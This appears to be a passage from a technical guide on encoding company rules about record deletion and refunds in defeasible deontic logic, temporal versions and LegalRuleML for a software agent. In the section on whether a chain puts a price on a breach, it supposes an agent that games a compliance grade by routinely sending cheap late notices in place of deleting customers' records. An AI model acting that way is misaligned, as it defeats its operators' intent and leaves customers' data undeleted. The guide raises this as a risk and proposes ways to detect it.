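notice: breach:t ⇒ O notify:[t, max]

Here t is a day and max is the last day the program considers. The duty to delete starts with the request and has no fixed end date. Deleting the record ends the duty from the next day. If the duty is still in force on day 31, the deadline has passed and the duty to notify begins. The "end" rule printed in the paper lifts the duty for only one day. Under that rule, a customer who paid an invoice on day 20 would owe it again on day 22 and be in breach on day 31, so the version above lifts the duty for all later days.

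### Three cases

With r2 > r1, and a program that checks each duty only after its deadline, the chain gives these results:

| Case | O delete | O notify | O report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the record on 20 March | +∂ | −∂ | −∂ |
| Agent misses the deadline but sends notice on 3 April | +∂ | +∂ | −∂ |
| Agent misses the deadline and sends no notice | +∂ | +∂ | +∂ |
| Record under legal hold from 10 March to 10 April | −∂ | −∂ | −∂ |

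In the first row, the agent has met the duty to delete, so the later duties in the chain do not apply. The second and third rows cover the two cases in which the agent fails to delete. In the last row, r2 defeats the duty to delete, so the agent has broken no duty and owes the customer no notice.

The last row would look the same if nobody had ranked r1 and r2. The company would then owe no notice only because it had never decided which clause prevails. As with the flagged refund, an auditor can tell the two situations apart only if the log also records the result for the opposite duty, which here is the duty to keep the record.

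Under the timed rules, the duty to delete returns on 11 April, once the hold has ended, but the "breach" rule checks only day 31, when r2 prevailed. The agent could keep the record for years without the program reporting a breach. The company needs a clause that sets a new deadline, such as 30 days after the hold ends.

### Confusing a hold with a breach

If the encoder leaves out r2 and records only that the agent kept the record, the program derives the duty to delete. It finds no deletion, so on 1 April it instructs the agent to notify the customer of a failure that never happened. Worse, the duty to delete is still in force, so an agent catching up on overdue work would destroy evidence.

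The opposite mistake is to treat lateness as an exception to r1, for example with the defeater late ⇝ ¬delete. The duty to delete then disappears on 1 April. Since −∂O delete now holds, the program also discards the duties to notify and report, so the agent can avoid every duty in the chain by waiting one day.

Governatori and Rotolo call a contrary-to-duty obligation a special kind of exception, which makes this mistake easy to make. They mean that it offers a second, less ideal way to comply, and they deny that it cancels or overrides the main duty. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) separates exceptions from breaches with a double ranking like Parent's, and counts an unmet duty as a violation unless a more specific duty overrides it.

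### Duties that last

The right test for a breach depends on the kind of duty. Governatori, whose compliance checker Regorous uses reparation chains, distinguishes several:

- A punctual duty applies at one moment. Under the Australian telecommunications code, a company must acknowledge a complaint made by phone immediately.
- An achievement duty requires the company to do something at least once before a deadline, such as acknowledging an e-mailed complaint within two working days.
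- A maintenance duty must hold throughout a period. For example, the company may not pursue a disputed debt while it is investigating the complaint.

Clause r1 is an achievement duty and r2 is a maintenance duty. The agent can comply with r1 on any of 30 days, but one deletion on any day of the hold breaches r2, and the agent cannot restore the record afterwards.

Governatori calls achievement duties preemptive if they can be met before they come into force. If r5 were preemptive, a 28 March warning of late deletion would count as notice. Duties that continue after their deadline are called perdurant. The 2007 paper contrasts a late payment, which the customer still owes, with a wedding cake, which nobody wants after the wedding. Deletion resembles the payment, since a customer who asked for it presumably still wants it on 1 April.

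In Regorous's notation, with OANPP for an achievement duty that is non-preemptive and perdurant, and OM for a maintenance duty, the clauses become:

chain: request ⇒ [OANPP] delete ⊗ [OANPP] notify ⊗ [OANPP] report
r2: hold ⇒ [OM] ¬delete

The encoder has made two choices that the text of r5 leaves open. An early warning doesn't count as notice, and a customer who hasn't been told by 5 April must still be told even after the privacy officer has received the report.

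### Remedies that don't undo the breach

Paying an invoice late with interest may leave the seller no worse off. A notice under r5 repairs much less, because the company still holds the data. According to *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), complying with a contrary-to-duty obligation leads to a better but still imperfect situation. Governatori mentions that compensation can be used to specify a less ideal outcome or to impose a penalty. The sign ⊗ looks the same in every case, so the encoder should record whether each remedy cancels the breach or only limits the harm.

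The difference matters because Regorous's definition of a compensated breach depends only on the remedies. Once the agent has notified the customer, the breach of r1 counts as compensated even if the agent never deletes the record. The definition is also recursive. If the agent neither deletes the record nor notifies the customer, but does report to the privacy officer, the report compensates for the missing notice, and so the missing deletion counts as compensated too. Governatori offers a stricter version in which a remedy that was itself breached and compensated for doesn't repair the original breach. The stricter version suits r5 better, though the company should also add a second deadline for deletion, with no remedy.

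### How checkers grade the result

Governatori and Rotolo define three grades for a case under a chain of duties. The case is ideal if the agent meets the first duty, sub-ideal if the agent breaches that duty but carries out a remedy, and non-ideal if the agent breaches every duty in the chain. Its grade for a whole rulebook is its worst grade on any chain. In Regorous, an ideal case is strongly compliant, and a case is weakly compliant if every breach has been compensated.

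Governatori's paper uses "weakly compliant" in two senses. In its definitions, the term refers to repaired breaches, but in the description of the program, it means that at least one way of carrying out the process complies. An auditor should therefore check which sense a particular report uses.

The grade can also depend on how the encoder wrote the rules. Governatori and colleagues describe a customer who must pay within 7 days, or else pay with 5% interest, or else with 10%. If the encoder wrote three separate rules, a customer who pays late with 10% interest has broken two of them and does not comply. If the encoder joined the three obligations in one chain, the same customer complies, which they consider the right legal result. A company that keeps its clauses separate for traceability therefore needs a checker that builds the chains before grading.

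The checker must also determine which duties were in force. The 2006 definition of the grades compares the facts with the chain and ignores priorities between rules. If a record is under legal hold, a checker that uses this definition alone finds a request but no deletion, notice or report, and grades lawful retention as an unrepaired breach. Governatori and Rotolo suggest combining their logic with defeasible logic. This solves the problem because r2 then removes the duty to delete before the checker grades the case.

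### When a chain meets other norms

A conflict in the middle of a chain can disable the rest of it. Suppose a clause forbids contacting customers under investigation for fraud, and this clause prevails over r5. If the agent misses the deadline for such a customer, it has no duty to notify. The program then discards the next element too, because an earlier duty in the chain was not in force, and the privacy officer never hears about the late deletion. The encoder can prevent this with a separate rule:

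O delete, ¬delete, ¬O notify ⇒O report

In the 2006 system, a remedy can also prevent a conflict, because two opposing duties form a genuine conflict only if neither has a remedy. Since r1 has one, an agent facing a request and a hold could keep the record under r2 and notify the customer under r5. This resolves the case without a priority, perhaps reasonably. But it means that the privacy team weakened r1 by adding r5, and that a team could strengthen its own clause by leaving out any remedy.

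### Alternative remedies

Some remedies offer a choice. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a boy, John, who eats a cake meant for guests and whose mother tells him to buy another or apologize. Their language has no "or", so they approximate the choice with two chains that list the remedies in opposite orders. For a notice by phone or e-mail, that would be:

request ⇒O delete ⊗ phone ⊗ email
request ⇒O delete ⊗ email ⊗ phone

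Either a call or an e-mail repairs the breach under both chains. In the 2012 system, however, a missed deletion would put the second element of each chain into force, so the agent would start with duties both to phone and to e-mail. A single atom, "notify", defined to cover calls and e-mails, is simpler.

### Whether a chain puts a price on a breach

A chain can make a breach look like an option with a penalty attached. Governatori and Rotolo partly accept this, writing that to the person bound by it, such a norm can mean "do x or you will be sanctioned", and that even the second option can be acceptable. If deleting a record takes an engineer an hour and sending an e-mail takes almost no effort, an agent that minimizes effort while staying weakly compliant would send the e-mail every time.

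Governatori and colleagues prove that if the program derives +∂O delete, it also derives −∂P ¬delete, so the logic never permits the agent to keep the record. A problem arises when a company tells the agent to avoid unrepaired breaches and grades repaired ones as successes. The chain ranks deletion above notice but doesn't specify by how much, and Governatori and Rotolo left degrees of violation to future work. The agent should therefore aim for the first duty in every chain, and the company should count repaired breaches separately. If the company sees hundreds of late notices a month, the agent has probably started treating r5 as an easier alternative to r1.

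## Amending and repealing encoded rules

A company that finds its agent sending late notices instead of deleting records would probably rewrite r5. Laws and policies also change for many other reasons. Pasetto (2022), in *A Computational Framework for Formalizing Rules and Managing Changes in Normative Systems*, points out that a change can make a compliant process non-compliant, or the reverse. The encoder therefore has to update the rules while keeping a record of what they required on earlier dates.

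### Kinds of change

Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, distinguish several kinds of change. Applied to r3, which permits refunds, the main ones are:

- **Derogation** adds an exception. A new clause might forbid refunds on gift cards, while the text of r3 stays the same.
- **Amendment** replaces part of the text. Clause r3 might become "the agent may refund a purchase within 60 days".
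- **Abrogation** repeals r3 for the future and normally preserves the effects it has already had.
- **Annulment** removes r3 together with its past effects, as if the company had never adopted it.

Abrogation is the hardest kind of change to define. Suppose a norm from 2006 classes anyone earning under 5,000 euros a year as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the legislature retroactively abrogates the first norm, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Lawyers may argue that someone earning 4,000 euros keeps the house but can't claim the medical aid. An abrogation can preserve some effects and end others, so a clause that repeals a rule should specify which effects end.

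### Ambiguous removals and belief revision

Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were the first to use logic to study changes to a legal code. They used "derogation" in a different sense, which Tamargo (2021) explains as eliminating a norm together with whatever part of the code implies it. This can be ambiguous, because several norms may imply the unwanted one only in combination.

For example, suppose the company wants to withdraw the agent's permission to refund gift cards. That permission follows from r3, which lets the agent refund purchases, and a glossary entry that counts gift cards as purchases. Deleting either would withdraw it, but deleting r3 would end the permission for all refunds, and deleting the glossary entry would stop every other clause about purchases from covering gift cards. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, resolve such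 ambiguities by ranking the norms. If the company ranked r3 above the glossary entry, it would delete the glossary entry.

The same problem arises when someone wants to give up a belief that follows from several others. In 1985 Alchourrón, Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors published a general theory of such changes, the AGM theory, whose postulates appeared earlier in the discussion of changing priorities.

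The theory suits norms better than beliefs in some ways. One postulate requires accepting every new input, which Broersen and colleagues consider reasonable for enacting a norm, although a person should sometimes reject new information. But they find the theory too general for norms, because one can often modify an old norm to make room for a new one instead of deleting it. The company could keep both r3 and the glossary entry by adding an exception for gift cards. *Norm-system revision* analyses derogation in this sense, as limiting a norm's scope by registering exceptions.

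### Why deleting the rule is not enough

Governatori and Rotolo first tried to represent repeals without dates. One method removes a conclusion and then rebuilds the rules from the conclusions that remain. They show that this can produce badly wrong rules. In their example, people with high incomes pay the top tax rate, and a taxpayer, Nino, has a high income. Removing "high income" from the conclusions leaves only "top rate", and the rebuilt rule makes everyone pay the top rate whatever they earn.

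Another method keeps r3 in the file and adds a defeater, ⇝ ¬allowed, that beats r3 but loses to any other rule permitting the refund, so it blocks only the effects of r3. However, r3 stays in the file even though the company meant to remove it, so Governatori and Rotolo think the method suits exceptions better than repeals.

Alternatively, the encoder could delete r3. The program would then treat every refund, past or future, as if r3 had never existed. This is right for annulment, but after an abrogation, the refunds the agent paid in May should still count as permitted. The encoder could add those permissions back one by one, but would have to reconstruct the history again whenever the company made a retroactive change.

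Keeping old copies of the file is not enough to handle an annulment. A copy from 20 May shows the rules as they stood that day, but not how the current rules apply to that day, which is what an annulment changes. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, Rotolo (2010) was later less critical of methods that edit the rules directly, finding that under some restrictions they capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation.

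### Adding dates to rules

Temporal defeasible logic attaches dates to the rules as well as to their conditions and conclusions. In the notation of Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, a rule has the form

(a:t ⇒ b:t′):t″

which means that a rule in force at t″ derives b at time t′ from a at time t. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a tax rule in force from 1 January. If someone's income has passed $100,000 by 31 January, their top rate on 28 February is 50%. On 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30%. Someone who files a return on 20 January faces a rate of 50%, and someone who files after 15 February faces 30%, although their incomes are the same.

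Retroactive changes need one more date. Governatori and Rotolo treat a legal system as a series of versions, each a snapshot of the rules and known facts. Each version has its own timeline covering past and future, so one can look up what held on 20 May according to the 1 June version. The encoder marks each rule and conclusion as transient, if it holds only at one moment, or persistent, if it continues until something ends it. Olson and colleagues, whose agent replans when people change its norms, give each norm a single time stamp, which is enough to tell which norm came later but not to backdate a change.

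Priorities can have dates too. In January 2007, South East Queensland banned watering gardens, except on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays for odd-numbered houses and on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays for even-numbered ones. Governatori and Rotolo represent this with three fixed rules whose priorities change with the day of the week.

### A refund on 20 May

Suppose r3 has been in force since 1 January. A customer buys a lamp on 18 May, the agent refunds it on 20 May, and the company removes r3 on 1 June. The logic in *Changing Legal Systems* has no deontic operators, so the example again uses the atom "allowed", which r3 makes true from the date of purchase onwards.

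The tag +∂ d@v means that something is provable for date d using version v. The program has to prove that a rule is in force before it can use the rule. On the day of the refund it derives:

1. +∂ 20 May@20 May purchase (a fact since 18 May)
2. +∂ 20 May@20 May r3 (in force since 1 January, and nothing has ended it)
3. +∂ 20 May@20 May allowed (from 1 and 2, with no opposing rule)

If the company abrogates r3, the June version makes the rule void (⊥) from 1 June. A void rule stays in the system but no longer has any effect. For the date of the refund, the program now derives:

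4. +∂ 20 May@1 June r3 (void only from 1 June)
5. +∂ 20 May@1 June allowed (as in line 3)

If the company annuls r3 with effect from 1 January, the June version makes the rule empty (∅) from that date, which amounts to taking it out of the system. Lines 4 and 5 become:

4. −∂ 20 May@1 June r3 (empty since 1 January)
5. −∂ 20 May@1 June allowed (no other rule supports it)

The program can't carry line 3 over from the May version either, because a conclusion survives into a later version only if the rule behind it still exists there. The refund therefore remains permitted after an abrogation but not after an annulment. Other refunds come out as follows:

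| Refund | Version of 20 May | After abrogation | After annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on 20 May | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Requested on 5 June for the May purchase | Allowed | Depends on the encoding | Not allowed |
| Requested on 5 June for a June purchase | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The middle row depends on whether the encoder marked the permission as persistent. If it is persistent, someone who bought a lamp in May can still return it in June. If the encoder made it transient and let r3 renew it every day, the permission ends with r3. The wording of r3 doesn't settle this, so the encoder should ask the owners of the refund policy.

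"Not allowed" here means only that the program can't derive a permission. But on a flagged account, if r3 had priority over r4, annulling r3 leaves r4 unopposed, and the June version forbids a refund that was permitted when the agent paid it. It would be unfair to blame the agent for this, so an auditor should judge the agent by the version of 20 May and use the June version only to decide what the company should do now. The log therefore has to record which version the agent used.

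Annulment also affects conclusions that other rules drew from r3. Suppose the company collects bulky items free of charge if a refund is allowed, and collects faulty items free of charge in any case. The collection rules are still in force, so the conclusion that the company owes a free collection could remain after the permission is annulled. To prevent this, Governatori and Rotolo trace everything that depends on the annulled conclusion and mark it as annulled too, unless it has independent support. The owner of an unwanted sofa then loses the free collection, but the owner of a faulty one keeps it. *Back to the future* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2007) had already distinguished changes that preserve past conclusions from changes that block them, but it gave no technical method for annulment.

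### Rules about rules

In the derivation above, someone had to enter the repeal by hand. A meta-rule, which is a rule that contains another rule, lets the program derive the change from the clause that makes it. The 60-day amendment could be written as:

m1: board_approval ⇒ (r3: purchase, within_60_days ⇒P refund)

*Deontic Meta-Rules* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) explains that a meta-rule such as m1 creates r3 if it doesn't exist and modifies it if it does. Without the board's approval, m1 doesn't apply and r3 stays as it was. An auditor can trace the new wording to the clause that authorized it.

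Amendments can conflict in the same way as other rules. If a second meta-rule, m2, gave customers 90 days, r3 would have two different contents at once, which the logic doesn't allow. The program would need a priority between m1 and m2 to decide which amendment prevails.

Meta-rules can also record that one rule depends on another. Olivieri and colleagues mention decrees that exist only to implement a particular law. Similarly, r5 makes sense only while r1 exists, so a meta-rule could remove r5 automatically when the company repeals r1. A meta-rule can also keep certain rules out of the system. Article 27 of the Italian constitution rules out any norm prescribing capital punishment, and a company could likewise bar any procedure that permits deleting records under legal hold.

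In their version, a meta-rule can't contain another meta-rule, and they leave changing priorities through meta-rules and handling dates to future work. Their version is also slower than basic defeasible logic. The time it needs grows at most with the fifth power of the size of the rulebook, so doubling the rulebook could multiply the time by 32.

### Maintaining the encoding

When a clause changes, the encoder can proceed like this:

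1. Record the kind of change, the date of the decision and the date from which it takes effect. A format such as LegalRuleML can store these dates with the rule.
2. Add the new version of the rule and give the old one an end date, without overwriting it.
3. List the rules that use its conclusion, directly or through other rules, and the rules that oppose it.
4. Check every priority that involves the rule, and recalculate those that came from specificity, rank or date.
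5. Run the stored test cases on the old and new versions.
6. Show the policy owners every case whose outcome changed, and ask whether they intended it.

Cristani and colleagues use realistic scenarios to check a new encoding, and the company can keep those scenarios for step 5. Software developers call this regression testing. The 60-day amendment shows why it is needed. Before the amendment, the specificity test ranked r4 above r3. The new r3 also requires within_60_days, which r4 doesn't mention. Neither rule is now more specific than the other, so the calculated priority disappears:

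| Purchase | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, within 60 days | Permitted | Permitted |
| Not flagged, after 60 days | Permitted | No rule applies |
| Flagged, within 60 days | Forbidden | Unresolved conflict |
| Flagged, after 60 days | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The retail team intended only the second row to change. The third changed by accident, and an agent that may do anything not forbidden would start paying refunds on flagged accounts. The same agent would also ignore the new limit, because the amended r3 doesn't forbid late refunds. The company could repair the encoding by explicitly adopting r4 > r3 and adding a rule against refunds after 60 days.

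Stored cases reveal such accidents only if one involves a recent purchase on a flagged account. For a small group of rules, the program can instead try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, few enough for a fast reasoner. Finding the affected rules is harder in a large system, and Pasetto calls for an efficient way to check which norms become relevant or irrelevant to a process after a change.

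### What has been built

Programs for temporal defeasible logic have existed since at least 2008. *Interactions between Normative Systems and Software Cognitive Agents* (Riveret, 2008) includes one in Prolog, and *A Java Implementation of Temporal Defeasible Logic* (Rubino and Rotolo, 2009) describes another with a graphical interface. *Implementing Temporal Defeasible Logic for Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Rubino, Governatori and Rotolo, 2010) presents an efficient program that handles persistence and retroactivity, and demonstrates it on a real regulation. *Computing Temporal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2013) adds an efficient algorithm for deriving all the conclusions of a theory.

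Algorithms for meta-rules are less developed. According to Olivieri and colleagues, earlier work that used meta-rules for norm change provided none. Their own paper provides algorithms and proves them correct, but these algorithms do not handle dates. The full method of *Changing Legal Systems*, with versions, meta-rules and annulment that spreads to dependent conclusions, therefore seems not to have been implemented.

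Newer reasoners have focused on other features. When Cristani and colleagues released Houdini in 2022, support for dates and durations was still planned, and Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues (2023) mention only deontic operators and numeric constraints as additions to Houdini. A company starting now could store dated versions of its rules, use ordinary software to select the version that applies to each case, and pass that version to a reasoner that does not support dates. This would handle amendments and simple abrogations. For an annulment, someone would have to create a corrected version for each past period and check by hand which later decisions depended on the annulled rule.

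## Storing and exchanging rules in LegalRuleML

A company can use LegalRuleML, a standard file format, to store dated versions of its rules along with each rule's source, author and priorities. The format uses XML, which encloses each piece of data in labelled text tags, so any program written to handle those tags can read the file. OASIS, a consortium that publishes technical standards, approved LegalRuleML on 30 August 2021.

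LegalRuleML extends RuleML, an older XML language for rules of all kinds. RuleML cannot express obligations, permissions or prohibitions. In *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, Lam and Hashmi (2017) describe this gap as a problem for legal contracts. Monica Palmirani of the University of Bologna and Guido Governatori chaired the committee that developed LegalRuleML, which uses the rule types of defeasible logic.

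### The refund clauses in XML

Suppose the company has adopted r4 > r3, and let X stand for a purchase. Following the examples in OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), the encoder could write:

```xml
<lrml:Statements key="refunds">
  <lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="r3">
    <ruleml:Rule key=":rule3" closure="universal">
      <lrml:hasStrength>
        <lrml:DefeasibleStrength key="strength3"/>
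      </lrml:hasStrength>
      <ruleml:if>
        <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri=":purchase"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
      </ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:then>
        <lrml:Permission>
          <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri=":refund"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Permission>
      </ruleml:then>
    </ruleml:Rule>
  </lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
  <lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="r4">
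    <ruleml:Rule key=":rule4" closure="universal">
      <lrml:hasStrength>
        <lrml:DefeasibleStrength key="strength4"/>
      </lrml:hasStrength>
      <ruleml:if>
        <ruleml:And>
          <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri=":purchase"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
          <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri=":flagged_account"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
        </ruleml:And>
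      </ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:then>
        <lrml:Prohibition>
          <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri=":refund"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Prohibition>
      </ruleml:then>
    </ruleml:Rule>
  </lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
  <lrml:OverrideStatement key="priority43">
    <lrml:Override over="#r4" under="#r3"/>
  </lrml:OverrideStatement>
</lrml:Statements>
```

A PrescriptiveStatement contains a norm, and the Permission and Prohibition tags are its deontic operators. A definition would go in a ConstitutiveStatement, whose conclusion can't contain a deontic operator. DefeasibleStrength corresponds to the arrow ⇒, and the Override near the end encodes the priority.

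The metadata go before the rules in the file. If r4 came into force on 1 January 2026 for customers in the European Union, its entries could be:

```xml
<lrml:LegalSources>
  <lrml:LegalSource key="clause4" sameAs="urn:example:fraud-procedure:r4"/>
</lrml:LegalSources>
<lrml:Times>
  <ruleml:Time key=":t1">
    <ruleml:Data xsi:type="xs:dateTime">2026-01-01T00:00:00</ruleml:Data>
  </ruleml:Time>
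</lrml:Times>
<lrml:TemporalCharacteristics key="period4">
  <lrml:TemporalCharacteristic key="start4">
    <lrml:forStatus iri="lrmlv:InForce"/>
    <lrml:hasStatusDevelopment iri="lrmlv:Starts"/>
    <lrml:atTime keyref="#t1"/>
  </lrml:TemporalCharacteristic>
</lrml:TemporalCharacteristics>
<lrml:Agents>
  <lrml:Agent key="encoder" sameAs="urn:example:staff:17"/>
</lrml:Agents>
<lrml:Roles>
  <lrml:Role key="author4" iri="urn:example:role:author">
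    <lrml:filledBy keyref="#encoder"/>
    <lrml:forExpression keyref="#r4"/>
  </lrml:Role>
</lrml:Roles>
<lrml:Jurisdictions>
  <lrml:Jurisdiction key="eu" sameAs="urn:example:area:eu"/>
</lrml:Jurisdictions>
<lrml:Associations>
  <lrml:Association>
    <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#clause4"/>
    <lrml:appliesTemporalCharacteristics keyref="#period4"/>
    <lrml:appliesJurisdiction keyref="#eu"/>
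    <lrml:toTarget keyref="#r4"/>
  </lrml:Association>
</lrml:Associations>
```

The Association links r4 to its source, dates and jurisdiction, and the Role records who encoded it. An Authority element can name whoever has the power to issue the clause, here the fraud team. The priority has its own key, so the encoder can link it to a source too.

These dates record when a clause is valid. They don't cover deadlines inside a clause, so the 30 days in r1 belong in the rule itself. Separate dates are useful when only part of a law changes. OASIS gives the example of US copyright law, where the usual range of statutory damages rose from $250–$10,000 to $750–$30,000 while the ban on infringement stayed the same. The encoder can write the ban once and attach several dated penalties to it.

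### Remedial duties

For r5, the encoder can put the two remedial duties in an ordered list and link the list to r1. With the atoms shortened to single words, that gives:

```xml
<lrml:PenaltyStatement key="r5">
  <lrml:SuborderList>
    <lrml:Obligation> notify </lrml:Obligation>
    <lrml:Obligation> report </lrml:Obligation>
  </lrml:SuborderList>
</lrml:PenaltyStatement>
<lrml:ReparationStatement>
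  <lrml:Reparation key="repair1">
    <lrml:appliesPenalty keyref="#r5"/>
    <lrml:toPrescriptiveStatement keyref="#r1"/>
  </lrml:Reparation>
</lrml:ReparationStatement>
```

The list works like a reparation chain, but clause r5 keeps a statement of its own, so it stays traceable.

The order of penalties is easy to get wrong. The Australian act on unlicensed credit business also sets a criminal penalty of 200 penalty units, two years in prison, or both. OASIS encodes these options as three successive duties in one list. Under the standard's definition, this makes prison due only if the offender fails to pay, although the act lets a court impose it immediately.

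### Rival readings of a clause

LegalRuleML can also store several readings of the same clause. OASIS illustrates this with a case from a court in Bologna about a benefit for freelancers. The law based the benefit on income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application. Italians reported income the year after they earned it, so no income met both conditions in the same year, and the rule, read literally, never applied. For an application in 1998, the freelancer wanted to use the income earned in 1996, while the employer wanted to use the income reported in 1996, which the freelancer had earned in 1995. The judge agreed with the freelancer.

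The encoder writes each of the three readings as a separate rule and groups them in an Alternatives element, which marks them as mutually exclusive. A Context element selects the reading to use and can link it to the judge's decision. The company could do the same for the two readings of when r4 requires the flag, and cite the fraud team's answer as the source for the chosen one. The file would also keep the rejected reading, and the encoder could explain the choice in a Comment, which has no effect on the rules.

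### From XML to conclusions

LegalRuleML only records rules. To find out whether the agent may refund a purchase, the company has to translate the file into a language that a reasoner can run. Lam and Hashmi wrote a translator for the reasoner SPINdle. It works roughly like this:

| LegalRuleML | Defeasible logic |
|---|---|
| ConstitutiveStatement | Strict rule, unless the file gives another strength |
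| PrescriptiveStatement | Defeasible rule, unless the file gives another strength |
| FactualStatement | Fact |
| Override | Priority |
| Penalty linked to a norm | Further duties after the sign ⊗ |

The refund clauses become:

r3: purchase(X) ⇒ P refund(X)
r4: purchase(X), flagged_account(X) ⇒ F refund(X)
r4 > r3

The first row of the table can lead an encoder to make a rule strict by mistake. Suppose the fraud team's glossary has a rule of thumb that three refunds in a month make an account suspicious. If the encoder enters it as a definition and forgets to mark it defeasible, the translator makes it strict, and no exception can block it when the facts are certain.

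The standard is independent of any particular logic, so someone also has to choose how the reasoner treats unresolved conflicts. Lam and Hashmi deliberately leave this choice open, but they suggest that ambiguity blocking usually suits definitions, while some legal settings call for ambiguity propagation between norms. Two companies could therefore load the same file and reach different decisions, as with the disputed record under r7.

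A LegalRuleML rule can have the violation of another norm as a condition, and such rules need particular care. If the condition refers to a duty, such as the duty to delete, the translator replaces it with "O delete, ¬delete", as expected. If it refers to a whole rule, the translation printed in the paper also counts that rule as violated when the rule's own conditions are not met. If r5 had "violation of r1" as its condition, the agent would then have to apologize for late deletion to every customer who had never asked for deletion. The encoder can avoid this by referring to the duty instead.

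The reasoner's version also omits most of the metadata, so when Lam and Hashmi convert a SPINdle theory back into LegalRuleML, they recover the rules and the remedies but lose the other details. The labels r3 and r4 survive, so an auditor can look them up in the original file, which the company should keep as the master copy. Deadlines remain a problem. In the sample contract that Lam and Hashmi translate, the duty to pay an invoice is an atom called payIn7days, so another program has to count the days.

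The translator was tested on an Australian telecommunications code with 6 definitions, 78 norms and 10 priorities. Translating it took longer than reading SPINdle's own format, but the time grew almost in proportion to the number of rules. The test measured time and memory, and didn't check whether the translated rules gave the right answers.

### Use in Europe

The best-documented use of LegalRuleML is in the European Union's work on reporting obligations. The European Commission's *CAMSS Assessment Summary LegalRuleML EIF Scenario* (2021) reported that several European projects had selected the standard. The Commission's *Building a Regulatory Reporting Metadata Vocabulary* (2023) included LegalRuleML in a process for extracting reporting obligations from legislation.

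Palmirani (2024), in *A LegalRuleML specialisation for reporting obligations*, proposed XML patterns for duties that depend on a condition. For example, the Commission must present a proposal if a law needs amendment, and must justify its conclusion if the law does not. The full example comes from a directive on investment funds, which requires the Commission to submit a report, accompanied "where appropriate" by a legislative proposal, before certain further acts enter into force.

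This example shows how hard it is to check XML by eye. The directive requires the report *before* the acts enter into force, but the encoded rule makes their entry into force a condition, so read literally, the duty begins when it is already too late. A person has to catch this mistake, but the encoded rule includes the text of the directive, which makes that easier. The file also defines an agent called "euCommission" and then refers to "euCommision". Software could catch this misspelling because the standard counts a reference to a missing key as an error.

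The European Commission's later work has centred on something simpler, a vocabulary for recording who must report what, to whom and by when. It released version 1.0.0 in October 2025. *Hybrid AI to Enhance Legal Drafting with LEOS* (Palmirani, Corazza and colleagues, 2025) describes templates based on this vocabulary for LEOS, the Commission's editor for drafting legislation. When a drafter fills in a template, the editor embeds the details in the XML of the law (Palmirani, 2025). This helps people find overlapping duties, but it doesn't require anyone to encode exceptions and priorities.

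No live system using LegalRuleML in 2025 or 2026 seems to be documented. There may be some, since *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that much work on turning legislation into code appears only on project pages and in conference talks. But the standard has not developed much since its approval. In its announcement, OASIS (2021) said the committee intended to develop use cases and editing tools. The committee's web page (OASIS, *LegalRuleML TC*) lists a repository of examples but no version after 1.0 and no approved explanatory guide. In 2017, Lam and Hashmi had already named the lack of reliable supporting software as the main obstacle.

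### ODRL and SHACL

Two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium cover some of the same ground. ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, describes what people may, must and must not do with things such as files and datasets. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, checks whether data meet given conditions. Both work with RDF, a format that stores facts as short subject–relation–object statements. For the refund clauses they compare as follows:

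| | LegalRuleML | ODRL | SHACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| r3 | Permission | Permission | Nothing to check |
| r4 | Prohibition | Prohibition limited to flagged accounts | A check that reports refunds on flagged accounts |
| r4 > r3 | Priority between the two rules | One setting for the whole policy | Implied by including the check |
| Sources, authors, dates | Standard elements | Extra metadata | Extra metadata |

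In ODRL, the company can specify that prohibitions always prevail over permissions, or the reverse. If it specifies neither, a conflict makes the whole policy void. Letting prohibitions prevail resolves the conflict between r3 and r4, but the company might later want to refund recalled goods even on flagged accounts. It would then have to fold that exception into r4, the practice that made clauses hard to trace.

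A practical advantage of SHACL is that existing software can run the check directly. PolicyKG, a system for encoding policies, produces SHACL. But a SHACL file shows only the outcome of the conflict. If r3 had prevailed, the encoder would have left out the check, and an auditor would see no sign that r4 existed. *DAOnt* (2026), which presents a data model for complying with the EU's Data Act, draws a similar contrast. It describes LegalRuleML as a language for formal reasoning that was not designed for everyday use with linked data. Rules for linked data can still include exceptions. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) writes its rules as database queries in SPARQL and adds separate rules that record which rule is an exception to which.

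### When an exchange format is worth the trouble

The two refund rules and their priority take nearly 40 lines of XML, not counting metadata, compared with three lines in Turnip plus a declaration for each atom. The extra length is reasonable if the rules have to move between organizations. A regulator could publish its rules once for hundreds of companies that use different reasoners, and a group of companies could share an encoding of the same law. A company might also want a neutral format because it has to keep records for longer than it expects to keep its current supplier.

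A company with one agent, one reasoner and a few dozen clauses can write its rules in the reasoner's own language instead of LegalRuleML, and keep a table with the source, author, approval and dates of each rule and priority. LegalRuleML is still useful as a checklist of what the table should contain. If every rule has a permanent label, a program can convert the table and the rules into XML later.

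## Assigning norms to software agents

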